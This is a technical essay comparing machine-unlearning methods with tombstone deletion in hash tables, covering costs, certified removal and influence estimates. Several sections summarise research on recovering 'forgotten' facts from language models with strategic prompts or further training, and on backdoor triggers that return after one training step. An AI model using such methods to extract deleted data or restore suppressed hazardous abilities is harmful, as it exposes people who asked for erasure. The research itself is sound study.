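A masked model fits this concept poorly, because the weights that the deleted data helped to set still affect its predictions. An old model file in a locked archive would fit better. The integer key that Go can leave in an array after a deletion would also fit better, since no lookup will find it.

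In the law review article *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad conclude that suppressing outputs takes few resources and scales well but often falls short of what the right to erasure requires. They suggest exact or certified methods for legally significant requests and filters for everyday safety. The exact and certified methods also give the company a record to show an auditor.

### Recovering answers with strategic questions

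*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tests how well hidden information stays hidden. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on facts about 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions about each, then applied six unlearning methods to make it forget some of those facts.

Two of the methods were masks. One put examples with wrong answers in the prompt, and the other added a learned prompt that steers the model away from the facts. Gupta and colleagues measured Forget Quality, which compares the model's behavior on questions about the forgotten authors with that of a model trained without those authors. A score near 1 means the two are hard to tell apart. The masks scored 0.405 and 0.266 with two authors to forget, and no more than 0.006 with 20. They did so poorly on these ordinary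 questions that Gupta and colleagues did not test them further.

The other four methods change the weights, and most did well on ordinary questions. Gupta and colleagues then had a second language model write strategic prompts and revise the ones that failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery. With 40 questions about two authors and eight kinds of prompt, there were 320 attempts per method.

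| Method | What it trains the model to do | Forget Quality | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Avoid the original answers | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | The same, with a simpler objective | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | Prefer plausible alternative answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | Redirect its internal response to the forgotten topics | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | | | 87.5% |

A model unlearned with SimNPO was almost indistinguishable from a retrained model on ordinary questions, but strategic prompts recovered answers from it nearly as often as from the model with no unlearning. Microsoft Research's announcement of the study, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), describes a gap between information looking forgotten and resisting recovery.

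The rates probably overstate how much the models remembered. When a person checked ten responses, the automated verdict was right for seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a plausible but made-up answer as a recovery. Some answers are also easy to guess. The paper's main example is the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which is Kuwait City. A model that had never seen this author might well give the same answer. Separating guesses from memories would require the recovery rate for a model trained without the two authors, but Gupta and colleagues compare their results with the model before unlearning.

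Results depended heavily on the prompts. Multiple-choice questions recovered answers from NPO, SimNPO and AltPO in only 45% to 50% of attempts. Translating the plain questions into seven other languages produced leaks in 2.95% of cases, although that test relied on word overlap with the reference answer and could miss correct answers phrased differently.

Still, the study points to a difference from hash tables. Every search for A follows the same path, so one tombstone handles them all. People can ask a language model for the same fact in many ways, and a method that blocks the expected questions may miss the others.

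The results are weaker evidence about members of the public whose data are somewhere in a huge training set. Gupta and colleagues deliberately taught the model 20 facts about each author, so it had much more to remember. But the results show that Kota's third condition needs a demanding evaluation, because a model can pass an ordinary one and still reveal the answers.

### Recovering answers with further training

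Anyone who has the weights can not only question the model but also train it further. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested how easily further training reverses unlearning. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to handle 100 deletion requests in a row on a language model with 6 billion weights. The requests were for scientific abstracts and computer code. They then briefly trained the model on the deleted texts. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy on the forget and retain sets for three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights.

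| Learning rate | Forget set: original → unlearned → retrained briefly | Retain set: original → unlearned → retrained briefly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 78.9 → 16.8 → 80.8 | 65.5 → 14.4 → 65.2 |
| 0.000005 | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0 | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0 |
| 0.00003 | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 |

At the two lower rates, unlearning seemed to have destroyed the model, but brief training repaired it. At the highest rate the damage was permanent, and the model was useless for everything else too.

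Xu and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a small change near the output can ruin a model's answers while leaving most of the earlier processing intact. They measured how far the model's internal responses had moved from the original. At the middle learning rate, this distance fell from 11.5 after unlearning to 1.4 after the repair. At the highest rate, it fell from 133 to 105.

This experiment alone does not prove that the deleted texts had survived in the weights. The repair used those same texts, so the model could have been relearning them, and its accuracy on the retain set recovered just as well. The paper's other results are more convincing. Training on a tenth of the forget set restored performance on the whole set, and training on unrelated data restored some of it, though more slowly.

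A simple example shows why two models with the same outputs can react differently to training. Suppose each model multiplies one internal feature by one weight. For a certain input, the retrained model has a feature of 1 and a weight of 2, while the unlearned model has a feature of 2 and a weight of 1, so both output 2. Both then take one training step toward the correct output, 3, changing only the weight. With a step size of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss, the retrained model's weight rises from 2 to 2.1 and the unlearned model's from 1 to 1.2. The retrained model now outputs 2.1 and the unlearned model 2.4.

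Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove a general version of this. If two models agree on a set of inputs but represent them differently internally, a single training step on the last layer can make the models disagree, by an amount that depends on how much their internal representations differ.

They also show that deleting records correctly sometimes requires the model to learn something new. In a dataset they constructed, a group of records cancels out a pattern that would otherwise be useful, so the model relies on an easier clue instead. A model retrained without that group learns the pattern. The group can be an arbitrarily small share of the data. A mask can only suppress what the original model learned, so it cannot add the missing pattern.

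Forgetting was more durable in one experiment by Xu and colleagues, which combined gradient ascent with training on retained data and used a technique called WAGLE to update only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and further training on part of the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. With a stronger update, accuracy fell to 27.8%, and training on unrelated data raised it to 31.5%.

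This forgetting lowered the model's score on the retain set by 10 to 14 points, most of which it did not recover. The repair was also a less demanding test than the earlier ones, because it used none of the deleted texts. Xu and colleagues call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible", which seems about right. The result matters most where an attacker has the weights but not the deleted data.

### Why no test of outputs can prove deletion

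Better questions would catch more failures, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no set of questions can settle the matter for neural networks in general. Take a model g that gives the right answers after a deletion, and the original model f, which learned from the deleted data. Build a third model that contains the last hidden layers of both, and give f's part a weight of zero:

output = (g's weights) · (g's features) + 0 · (f's features).

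The third model still contains all of f's features, but it gives the same answer as g to every possible input. It therefore gets the same score as g on any test that uses only outputs, including accuracy on the deleted data, distance from a retrained model's answers, and membership tests, which use a model's answers to infer whether a record was in its training data.

In the averaging model, this would mean computing the prediction as 1 × 3 + 0 × 5, which always gives 3 but keeps the old average in the file.

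The proof assumes that the tester doesn't know how the model is built. If the tester knows that a model consists of a single weight and returns it, one query reveals the whole model. A linear model with d known features takes d suitable queries. The proof shows that outputs alone cannot rule out that an unlearning method hides data in this way, but it doesn't show that real methods do so. Similarly, lookups in a hash table cannot reveal whether its array contains tombstones.

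Experiments with real unlearning methods show that much of the forgotten information remains inside the network. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used 14 methods to make small networks forget one class, such as the handwritten digit 3. After almost every method, including deleting the output for that class, the network recognized at most 0.6% of the forgotten images. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's hidden layers to test what information was still there.

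A network retrained without 3s can still partly distinguish them from other digits, so the researchers used five retrained networks as the standard instead of a probe score of zero. Deleting the output did not change any probe score. After gradient methods, the networks relearned the class too easily, while some other edits removed more than retraining would have. No approximate method matched the retrained networks on every probe.

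A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model by adding altered images to its training data. The model behaves normally unless an image contains a certain trigger, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues altered 1% of the training images to plant three types of trigger in networks that classify small photographs. They assumed the defender had found only a tenth of the altered images.

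Retraining without the known tenth of the altered images barely helped, because the model still learned the rule from the rest. The attack succeeded 76% to 100% of the time, depending on the trigger. Editing a single layer to remove the directions that best separated the known altered images from clean ones reduced the success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, with almost no loss of accuracy on normal images.

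The edit had worked far better than retraining by any test of outputs, but probes still found the trigger in earlier layers. After an edit to the last layer, one further training step on a small batch that included a few altered images brought the attack's success rate back to between 76% and 100%. After an edit to a middle layer, recovery took five steps, and across the experiments it took one to ten. A network that had never had the backdoor stayed at 1% to 2% after the same single step. This comparison rules out the possibility that the edited network learned the trigger from the new batch, which makes the evidence stronger than in most tests of further training.

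### When hiding is enough

A mask is most likely to work if few people can query the model and the answers are simple. For example, a hospital classifier that only staff can use and that returns one of ten labels leaves little room for strategic questions. A public chatbot is much harder to protect because anyone can keep rephrasing a request, but its operator can watch for suspicious queries and improve the filter when something gets through.

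This protection ends when the weights leave the operator's control. Someone who downloads a model can run it without the filter, and further training may undo an update that changed the weights only slightly. Publishing a masked model is like sharing a hash table's array with the tombstones still in it. Differential privacy still protects people in this case, and so does exact retraining, at least for data that doesn't also appear in other people's records.

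Whether a mask is enough also depends on the operator's goal. A person may want a model to stop revealing an old address, and a well-tested mask can do that on a hosted service. A mask does nothing for someone who objects to a company using their data at all. For lawfully collected data, a mask seems reasonable as a temporary measure if the company has deleted the source and set a date for the next training run. The mask then acts like a tombstone before a rebuild. Without a date, it is hard to see how masking differs from keeping the data's influence indefinitely.

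Copyright disputes raise a similar distinction. If a rights holder complains that a model reproduces passages from a book, the operator can block outputs that match the text too closely, although the filter needs a copy of the book or something derived from it. Blocking outputs does not address a complaint that the developer trained on the book without permission.

For safety, matching a retrained model may not be the right goal. In the backdoor study, a retrained model was still dangerous, and a dangerous ability can likewise come from data that nobody thought to delete. The important question is whether an attacker can restore the behavior, and how much effort that takes. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) measures this for LOCUS, a method for removing a chosen ability from a language model. After 100 steps of further training on 100 examples, models treated with LOCUS scored 58.4%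 on a four-option test of hazardous biological knowledge, compared with 64.5% after ordinary gradient ascent and about 25% for guessing. LOCUS made recovery slower, but an attacker with the weights and a small set of examples could still restore much of the ability.

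## Whether the cost trade-off carries over

An operator who masks a record or updates a model approximately usually plans to retrain later, which saves money only if one retraining can cover many deletions. Programmers who use tombstones reason the same way about rebuilds. Computer scientists have analyzed this approach in detail using amortized cost, which is the total cost of a long run of operations divided by their number.

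### The cost of rebuilding a hash table

Suppose a table has n slots and a load factor of 1 − 1/x. A rebuild goes through all n slots. The number of insertions between two rebuilds, which Bender and colleagues call the rebuild window, is traditionally n/(2x).

With a million slots and x = 10, the table holds 900,000 keys and has 100,000 free slots. The program rebuilds it after every 50,000 insertions, so rebuilding processes an average of 1,000,000 / 50,000 = 20 slots per insertion, or 2x in general. This average doesn't depend on the table's size, because a table ten times as large takes ten times as long to rebuild, but the program rebuilds it a tenth as often.

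The traditional window keeps tombstones from crowding the table. If the program deletes one key for each key it inserts, 50,000 insertions leave at most 50,000 tombstones. These occupy at most half of the free slots, so keys and tombstones together never fill more than 95% of the array.

### How tombstones can speed up insertions

Rebuilding is only part of the work, because insertions are slow in a nearly full table. Donald Knuth found in 1963 that if a program fills a table to a load factor of 1 − 1/x without deleting anything, the next insertion examines about (1 + x²)/2 slots on average. That is about 50 slots when the table is 90% full and about 5,000 when it is 99% full.

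The slowness comes from keys crowding together by chance. In a table that is 90% full, any 100 neighboring slots are the home slots of 90 keys on average, but the number often differs from 90 by 9 or 10. Sometimes it exceeds 100, and the surplus keys spill into the slots to the right. Unbroken runs of 100 or so full slots are therefore common.

Searches slow down much less than insertions. Bender and colleagues study tables that keep the keys in each run in order of their home slots, as Robin Hood hashing does, so a search can stop when it reaches a key with a later home slot. This takes about x steps. An insertion has to shift keys to the right until it finds room, and it may have to go to the end of the run.

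A tombstone gives an insertion room earlier. Insertions make runs longer at their ends, while deletions tend to leave tombstones in the middle, where later insertions can use them. Bender and colleagues prove that this effect is strong enough to change how insertion time grows with x. If R is the rebuild window and the program alternates between insertions and deletions, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

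insertion cost ≈ x · √(n/R),

search cost ≈ x + x · √(R/n).

A longer window lets more tombstones accumulate, which speeds up insertions. Searches hardly slow down as long as R stays well below n. The table below applies these formulas to an array that is 99% full, so x = 100. The figures are scaling estimates, not exact slot counts.

| Method | Insertion | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Eager repair | x² = 10,000 | x = 100 |
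| Tombstones, rebuild every n/(2x) insertions | x^1.5 = 1,000 | x = 100 |
| Tombstones, window only slightly shorter than n | x = 100 | x = 100 |

Eager repair performs worst because it restores the table that would exist without the deleted key, including its long runs. Programmers traditionally rebuilt tables frequently to keep tombstones from slowing searches, but Bender and colleagues show that they could often wait much longer between rebuilds.

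A longer window also helps when a program makes a run of insertions before deleting anything. If such a run fills a short window, none of the insertions encounters a tombstone. To fill a long window, the run has to start from a much emptier table, where insertions are fast anyway. But no window length brings both insertions and searches down to exactly order x, since at least one always keeps a small extra factor that grows slowly with x.

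Bender and colleagues remove this last factor with a method called graveyard hashing, which deliberately adds tombstones. Each rebuild clears the old tombstones and places n/(2x) new ones at even intervals. With a million slots and x = 10, that is 50,000 tombstones, one for every 20 slots. The next rebuild comes after n/(4x) = 25,000 insertions and deletions combined, so rebuilding processes an average of about 40 slots per operation. Every operation then takes expected time of order x, even without deletions.

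Quaye and Taylor (2025), in *Optimizing Quotient Filters using Graveyard Hashing*, added graveyard hashing to the quotient filter, a compact structure that stores short fingerprints of keys, and found the speed of insertions and lookups competitive. To avoid the pauses that full rebuilds cause, Chesetti, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Zombie Hashing*, redistribute tombstones within small stretches of the array as the program runs. Their method keeps tables 95% full without downtime.

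In a model, traces of deleted data have no comparable benefit. The residual from one approximate update does not make the next update faster or more accurate, and in certified removal it uses up the budget. The closest counterpart to a graveyard tombstone is the random noise that the operator adds before training. In both cases the operator accepts a drawback in advance so that later operations take less work, but the noise reduces accuracy, while the tombstones only take up space.

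### The cost of retraining per deletion

The removal budget makes it possible to calculate an amortized cost for a model too. In the earlier example of a logistic regression with a million records, the budget covered 228 removals. Each retraining pass reads a million records, so each removal's share is 1,000,000 / 228, or about 4,400 records per pass.

In general, dividing the budget by the worst-case bound for one removal gives

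removals before retraining ≈ σελ²n / (4γC²c).

Dividing n by this number gives the cost per removal for each pass:

4γC²c / (σελ²).

If the noise σ and the penalty λ stay fixed, the average retraining time per removal does not depend on the number of records, n. A dataset ten times as large takes ten times as long to retrain on, but the budget also covers ten times as many removals. The hash table behaves the same way, since the work per insertion is 2x whatever the table's size.

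The noise and the penalty act somewhat like the free slots in a table. Halving the share of free slots, from 10% to 5%, doubles the rebuilding work from 20 to 40 slots per insertion. Halving the noise doubles the retraining work to about 8,800 records per removal, and halving the penalty quadruples it to about 17,500.

However, an operator with more data might not keep these settings fixed. More data makes overfitting less likely, so the operator may choose a weaker penalty. More noise also becomes affordable, because the random tilt in the loss matters less when more records pull against it. The results differ widely:

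| Change when the dataset grows from 1 million to 10 million records | Removals before retraining | Records per removal for each pass |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and penalty stay fixed | 2,280 | 4,400 |
| Penalty falls by a factor of √10 | 228 | 44,000 |
| Noise rises by a factor of 10 | 22,800 | 440 |

The match with the hash table depends on what the operator holds constant. It also rests on a worst-case bound for convex models, and the tighter bound that Guo and colleagues calculate from the actual updates allows many more removals. No such bound has been proven for neural networks in general, so there is no amortized cost to calculate for them.

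Retraining also requires the operator to store the training records separately, because the model does not contain them. Rebuilding a hash table needs no separate copy, since the array already holds all the keys. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, cite a proof that exact unlearning can require storing the entire dataset even for linear classifiers.

### The cost of the updates

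The 4,400 records cover only the retraining, but the updates between retrainings also take computation. In a hash table, leaving a tombstone takes one search and one write. That work and the work of rebuilding both grow with x, and neither outgrows the other.

In certified removal, the slow step in an update is inverting the matrix H, which takes on the order of d³ operations for a model with d features, regardless of the number of records. Reading one record takes about d operations, so with 1,000 features, one inversion is roughly as much work as reading a million records. In the logistic regression example, the updates would take more work than retraining unless training made more than 200 passes through the records.

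Measured times show the same imbalance. On the scene photographs, each removal took Guo and colleagues 0.48 seconds, and retraining added an average of only about a hundredth of a second, so the updates took almost all of the time. If the budget had covered only 1,000 removals, the average would have risen from about 0.49 to 0.60 seconds. The operator could then have used less noise or a weaker penalty, and the model would have lost less accuracy. A bigger budget saves little time once retraining makes up a small share of the total.

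The house-number classifier had the opposite problem, because its guarantee covered only ten removals. Spread over those ten, the 1.5 hours of retraining adds about nine minutes to each removal. A single update is 20,000 times as fast as retraining, but with this added time the method is only about ten times as fast as retraining every time.

For some methods, updates also become slower as deletions accumulate. Mercuri and colleagues describe a definition under which an unlearning algorithm is "strong" if the time per update grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of updates, and "weak" if it grows like a power of that number. Between the thousandth and the millionth deletion, the time per update might double for a strong algorithm, but it would increase a thousandfold for a weak one whose time grows in proportion to the number of updates.

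### Measured savings over a series of requests

Few experiments follow a neural network through many deletion requests. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* reports one. The table shows the total time in seconds for SALA, the paper's estimate-based method, over eight requests to delete 1,000 photographs each, excluding the original model's training.

| Method | Preparation | After one request | After eight requests |
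|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining each time | 0 | 1,265 | 9,854 |
| SALA with a fast estimate | 50 | 111 | 461 |
| SALA with an estimate from many extra models | 46,212 | 46,419 | 47,715 |

The version with the fast estimate was about 21 times as fast as retraining over the whole series. The last version took about 188 seconds per request after preparation, compared with 1,232 for retraining. At those rates, its total time, including preparation, would fall below that of retraining after about 45 requests.

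The fast estimate lost some precision. After the first request, the model that used it was right about 94.5% of the deleted photographs, almost the same as a retrained model. After the eighth, it was right about 96.4% and the retrained model about 93.8%, which suggests that the model with the fast estimate still held some information from the deleted photographs. However, the average gap for individual photographs did not grow. Eight requests are too few to show how long this would last, and the operator never had to retrain during the experiment.

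Exact methods that store sums never have to reach that point. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deleted 1,000 records one after another from linear models, and the final weights differed from those of retrained models by less than a billionth. The predictions on test images were identical. With 45,000 images, recomputing the weights from the stored sums was 52 to 70 times as fast as retraining, and updating a stored inverse of the matrix instead was 158 to 193 times as fast. SISA, which retrains only the affected shard, was 4 to 14 times as fast.

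With d features, solving for new weights takes about d³/3 operations even if only one record has been deleted, so this method can be at most about 3N/d times as fast as retraining on N records. For 45,000 records and 1,000 features, that limit is 135. When the procedure also chooses settings and labels extra images, the speed-up depends on how many of those choices the program has to recheck. On datasets with 100 to 200 classes, many choices were close, and the whole procedure was only about three times as fast as a complete rerun.

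SISA also saves less retraining if the operator collects requests before acting on them. With 20 shards, a batch of 60 randomly chosen deletions would affect about 19 of them, so the operator would have to retrain nearly everything. Waiting makes a hash table rebuild more worthwhile because the program does the same work however many tombstones there are.

The next table compares each method with rebuilding or retraining after every request. The experiments used different data and hardware, so only large differences mean much.

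| Method | Approximate saving |
|---|---|
| Tombstones in a table with a million slots, 90% full | Tens of thousands of times |
| Certified removal, scene photographs | 250 times |
| Stored sums, one linear model | 52 to 193 times |
| SALA with a fast estimate, eight requests | 21 times |
| SISA | 4 to 14 times |
| Certified removal, house numbers | 10 times |

*ERASE* (2026), a benchmark for recommender systems unrelated to the masking method of the same name, suggests that unlearning is efficient enough for practical use if it is at least 1,000 times as fast as retraining. In this list, only tombstones meet that standard. The threshold seems somewhat arbitrary, since a company whose training runs cost millions could save a lot with a 20-fold speedup. But the gap in speed helps explain why programmers use tombstones routinely, while operators of large models rarely have such an easy option.

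### Local repair

A programmer can avoid tombstones by using eager repair, which takes a moderate amount of work. In a table with a million slots that is 90% full, the repair checks about 55 slots on average before it reaches an empty one. That is more than the 20 slots of rebuilding per insertion, but still a tiny part of the array.

Even a complete rebuild can consist of local steps. *Catalan Hashing* (2026), which extends linear probing to items of different lengths, describes a table that a program rebuilds one stretch at a time. The layout of each stretch depends only on the items whose home slots lie there, so the program can finish one stretch without looking at the others.

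A hash table repair can stop at the next empty slot. An ordinary neural network has no similar stopping point, so the operator has to choose between an approximate update that takes little compute and full retraining, which may take thousands of times as much. SISA and stored sums fall between the two in compute, but they are available only if the developer chose them before training.

Some models have records that an operator can delete without any work. A support vector machine, for example, separates two classes with a boundary that depends only on the records closest to it. Lu and colleagues call the records that determine a model its core set. If a system stores only the core set and the model, deleting any other record requires no work. Go's maps similarly leave no tombstone if the deleted key's group has an empty slot.

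Suppose the core set contains 1,000 of a million records, and people ask for deletion at random. Only one request in 1,000 involves the core set and makes the system retrain on the 999 core records that remain. On average, the system processes about one record per deletion for each pass, far fewer than the 4,400 in the certified removal example.

This saving depends on a weaker definition of deletion. Full retraining might bring in records that were not in the old core set, but Lu and colleagues compare the model after deletion with one trained only on what is left of that set. They argue that this is enough if an attacker can see only what the system stores. For their guarantee, they also assume that people don't use the system's random choices to decide what to delete.

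### What prompts a rebuild

A program can count tombstones exactly, and Go uses this count to decide when to rebuild. If a programmer forgets to include the rebuild, the mistake becomes noticeable because searches get slower. In ordinary linear probing, once tombstones have filled every free slot, a search for a missing key has to scan the entire array.

A model with a large residual answers just as quickly as a retrained one, and its answers may look just as good. In the SALA study, a model updated with an approximate method called SalUn came within 2 percentage points of a retrained model's accuracy on each of new, retained and deleted photographs. But a membership test designed for unlearned models could tell deleted photographs from ones the model had never seen with 92% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. An operator who monitored only average accuracy would have seen no reason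 to retrain.

Measuring the residual directly can use up the compute that an approximate update saves, because the operator needs retrained models to find out how far each deleted record's output is from what retraining would give. The SALA study used dozens of retrained models for its most reliable estimates, which is why that version took so long to prepare.

Certified removal doesn't require the measurement, because the operator can use its running total of worst-case bounds to decide when to retrain. This usually leads to retraining earlier than necessary. The total only rises until retraining, whereas a busy hash table clears some tombstones without a rebuild because insertions reuse their slots.

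The two kinds of delay also harm different people. Delaying a rebuild slows searches for the table's own users, so its operator has a reason to rebuild. Delaying retraining leaves a residual that mainly affects the people who asked for deletion, who usually cannot detect it. An operator who saves money by waiting may therefore keep putting off retraining unless a certificate, an auditor or a regulator sets a limit.

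### Routine replacement as the rebuild

Many companies regularly replace their models with better ones. If a company leaves deleted records out of the next training run, it does not have to pay for a separate retraining. The replacement could then remove the influence of those records at almost no extra cost, much as a rebuild clears tombstones from a hash table.

Whether this works with a removal budget depends on how often people ask for deletion. Suppose a company replaces its model every six months (182 days) and the budget covers 228 removals. With one removal a day, the company replaces the model before the budget runs out. With ten a day, the budget lasts less than 23 days, and the company has to retrain seven times between replacements.

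A neural network without a proven bound has no budget against which to check whether six months between retrainings is too long. If deletion requests arrive evenly, people wait three months on average for the new model, and some wait nearly six. Until then, the old model still uses the deleted data, so the company would need a mask or an approximate update.

The replacement also has to start from new weights. A developer who saves money by continuing to train the old model carries its contents into the new one, much as a programmer would by copying an array with its tombstones and displaced keys. But a model trained from new weights needs enough computation to become good. In *ERASE*, some updated models made better recommendations than retrained ones, probably because the benchmark limited every training run to one day and retraining needed longer. A company with a similar limit might prefer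 to keep updating the old model.

Finally, a program discards the old array after a rebuild, while companies often keep old models available for customers whose products depend on them. Replacing a model does not complete the deletion of a record until the company also withdraws every earlier model trained on that record.

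## Whether one item's influence can be picked out

Eager repair takes little computation because a program can find every key that the deleted key displaced. One objection to comparing hash tables with models is that no similar search can find a record's influence on a model, because that influence is not discrete, as a key is. "Not discrete" can mean at least four things, and each has a counterpart in a hash table.

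| What "not discrete" can mean | Counterpart in a hash table's array | A model that allows exact deletion anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The influence has no single location | A's arrival also displaced B and C | The average of the training data |
| The influence comes in degrees | One key may displace many others, another none | Ridge regression, where unusual records pull harder |
| The influence depends on the other data | A displaces B only if B is in the table too | A model that memorizes one label per group |
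| The influence depends on order and randomness | Keys that arrive first take the better slots | Linear regression trained in stages |

A hash table's answers are discrete, since a lookup either finds a key or doesn't, but its array is no more discrete than a model's weights. The right-hand column suggests that none of the four properties alone rules out exact deletion.

Location is the easiest to dismiss, since Cao and Yang's sums have no separate place for any record and still allow exact deletion.

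Differences in the degree of influence cause less trouble than the other two properties. They matter mainly for approximate updates, because subtraction from a sum removes large and small shares equally well. An operator cannot ignore an influence just because it is small, since a leftover weight of 0.001 can reveal a deleted record.

### When influences do not add up

Take a ridge regression with a single weight, w, which predicts y as w times x. With a penalty of 0.1, training gives

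w = Σxy / (Σx² + 0.1).

Suppose the training data are two identical records, each (1, 1). Then w = 2/2.1 = 0.952. With only one of them, w = 1/1.1 = 0.909, so removing one record lowers w by 0.043. Removing both lowers w to 0, a drop of 0.952. That is eleven times the sum of the drops from removing each record alone, because each has little effect on w while the other is still there.

Exact deletion is still easy. For each deleted record, the program subtracts 1 from both stored sums and recalculates w, without having to measure how much influence either record had.

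Records can also cancel each other out. If the data are (1, 1) and (1, −1), then Σxy = 0 and w = 0. Deleting the second record raises w to 0.909, so the deletion adds a pattern to the model. A program that stored only the weight could not compute this new value, but one that stored the sums could.

Updates that start from a network's weights can have great difficulty with such cases. Dolgova and colleagues tested two common methods on the dataset they built to show that deletion can require new learning. Training on the deleted records with random labels never reached the retrained model's balance of features, however long it ran. Gradient ascent did reach it, but under some settings it needed almost as much training time as retraining from scratch.

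Cianfarani and Cohen describe a more extreme dependence on other data. In their model of deletion requests, the data come from groups whose records all have the same label. The best possible learner memorizes the label of every group it has seen and guesses for the rest. The learned model therefore changes only when every record from a group is gone. If a group has 50 records, the first 49 deletions have no effect, and the 50th erases the label.

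It makes little sense to ask which of the 50 records the model learned the label from. Yet a program could handle every deletion exactly by counting the records left in each group and erasing the group's label when the count reaches zero.

Cianfarani and Cohen use this model to study how much damage people can do by choosing what to delete. Suppose two groups are equally common and people can delete up to half the expected size of the dataset. Each group then has about an even chance of being small enough to delete completely. People who know the size of both groups can target the smaller one, while people who act alone have to guess. With a large dataset, the model's expected error after the deletions is about 19% when people know the sizes and 12.5% when they act alone.

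They also trained a neural network on 25,000 small photographs and retrained it as they removed 9,000 of them. When they removed photographs at random, accuracy fell to 83.2%. They then estimated how much each photograph adds to accuracy when combined with various selections of the others. When they removed the most valuable photographs first, accuracy fell to 81.6%. When they also recalculated the values as they removed photographs, it fell to 62.7%. A photograph's value seems to depend heavily on which others remain.

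Non-additive influence is therefore a problem for anyone who wants to give each record a fixed score, but it does not prevent deletion. Efficient deletion depends on whether training keeps a summary from which a program can subtract a record and then recalculate the model with little computation. A program can always subtract a record from the dataset, but recalculating the model from the dataset means retraining.

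### Why gradient descent keeps no such summary

Bourtoule and colleagues' objection to using sums for neural networks was that each training step depends on the weights left by earlier steps. A small calculation shows what this does to deletion. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and always predicts w². The weight starts at 1, and the program trains once on each of the targets 2, 4 and 9, in that order. Each step adds

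0.1 × (target − w²) × w,

which is gradient descent on the squared error with a step size of 0.025.

| | Weight with the 2 | Weight without the 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| After the 2 | 1.100 (+0.100) | |
| After the 4 | 1.407 (+0.307) | 1.300 (+0.300) |
| After the 9 | 2.395 (+0.988) | 2.250 (+0.950) |

The program could have recorded that the 2 raised the weight by 0.1. Subtracting 0.1 from the final weight gives 2.295, but retraining gives 2.250. The difference comes from the steps on the 4 and the 9, which were larger because the 2 had already raised the weight. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, describe amnesiac machine learning, which does this kind of subtraction on neural networks. It is fast, but it doesn't remove the deleted record's effect on later steps.

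There is a formula that estimates those later effects. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, use it to study the removal of a record from a single training step, s. If T is the total number of steps, the final weights change by approximately

η · (I − ηH_{T−1}) · … · (I − ηH_{s+1}) · g,

where g is the slope that the record contributed at step s, η is the step size (taken as constant here) and H_k describes the curvature of the loss at step k. Each bracket shows how one later step enlarged or reduced the original effect.

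In the example, the 2 contributed 0.1, the step on the 4 multiplied this by 1.037, and the step on the 9 multiplied it by 1.306, so the estimate is 0.135. The true difference is 0.144. The estimate is slightly wrong because its factors come from the original run, where the curvature already depended on the deleted record.

In a neural network, each bracket is a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. A model with a billion weights would have a matrix with 10¹⁸ entries for every training step, so Wang and colleagues approximate the product. They estimated the influence of each batch on a language model with 410 million weights and found that it was high briefly at the start, low for most of training, and higher again toward the end. An early text also lost influence if later batches contained similar texts. Two copies of the same text can therefore have different influences depending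 on when the model trained on them.

Order affects the whole model too. If the program in the example trains on the 9, then the 4, then the 2, the final prediction is 2.55 instead of 5.73. More passes with shrinking steps would bring both results toward the average, 5. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) explains that order does not affect the final solution for bowl-shaped losses. For neural networks, order can determine which of many low points training reaches.

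Even with a convex loss, the final weights can depend on the order of the training data if training stops before reaching the minimum. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* proves this for a linear regression trained in two stages, where a penalty in each stage keeps the weights near their previous values. Training on dataset A and then B gives different weights from training on B and then A. If an operator applies the same gradient ascent to both models, their predictions diverge exponentially with the number of steps. After enough steps, at most one of the two models can be close to a given retrained model.

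The paper's experiments tested unlearning a safety dataset from language models trained in stages, and the models usually forgot it most slowly when it came last. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of the learned refusals by 14.9 when the dataset came first and by 2.9 when it came last. Changes in accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by more than 20 percentage points between training orders.

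These results apply only to methods that use nothing but the forget set. In the two-stage regression, an operator who had kept the sums for each stage could subtract a record from its stage and recalculate the stages in their original order. This would give exactly the same result as retraining, even though the order affects the weights. Order is an obstacle only when the program has to repeat the training steps, as in a neural network.

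### Estimating influence without retraining

Researchers who want to know what a group of records contributed to a model often use influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. An influence function estimates how the weights would change if training gave a record slightly less importance, then extends that estimate to removing the record altogether. For a group of records S, the estimated change is

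H⁻¹ · Σ gᵢ, summed over the records in S,

where gᵢ is the slope of record i's error at the trained weights and H is the curvature of the loss on all the data. The Newton step in certified removal has almost the same formula, but it uses the curvature of the loss on the remaining data only.

The two identical records show how much this matters. Each has a slope of −0.048 at the trained weight. The curvature is 2.1 with both records, 1.1 with one, and 0.1 with neither.

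| Method | Estimated drop in w, one record removed | Estimated drop in w, both removed |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.023 | 0.045 |
| Rescaled influence function | 0.043 | 0.087 |
| Newton step | 0.043 | 0.952 |
| Retraining | 0.043 | 0.952 |

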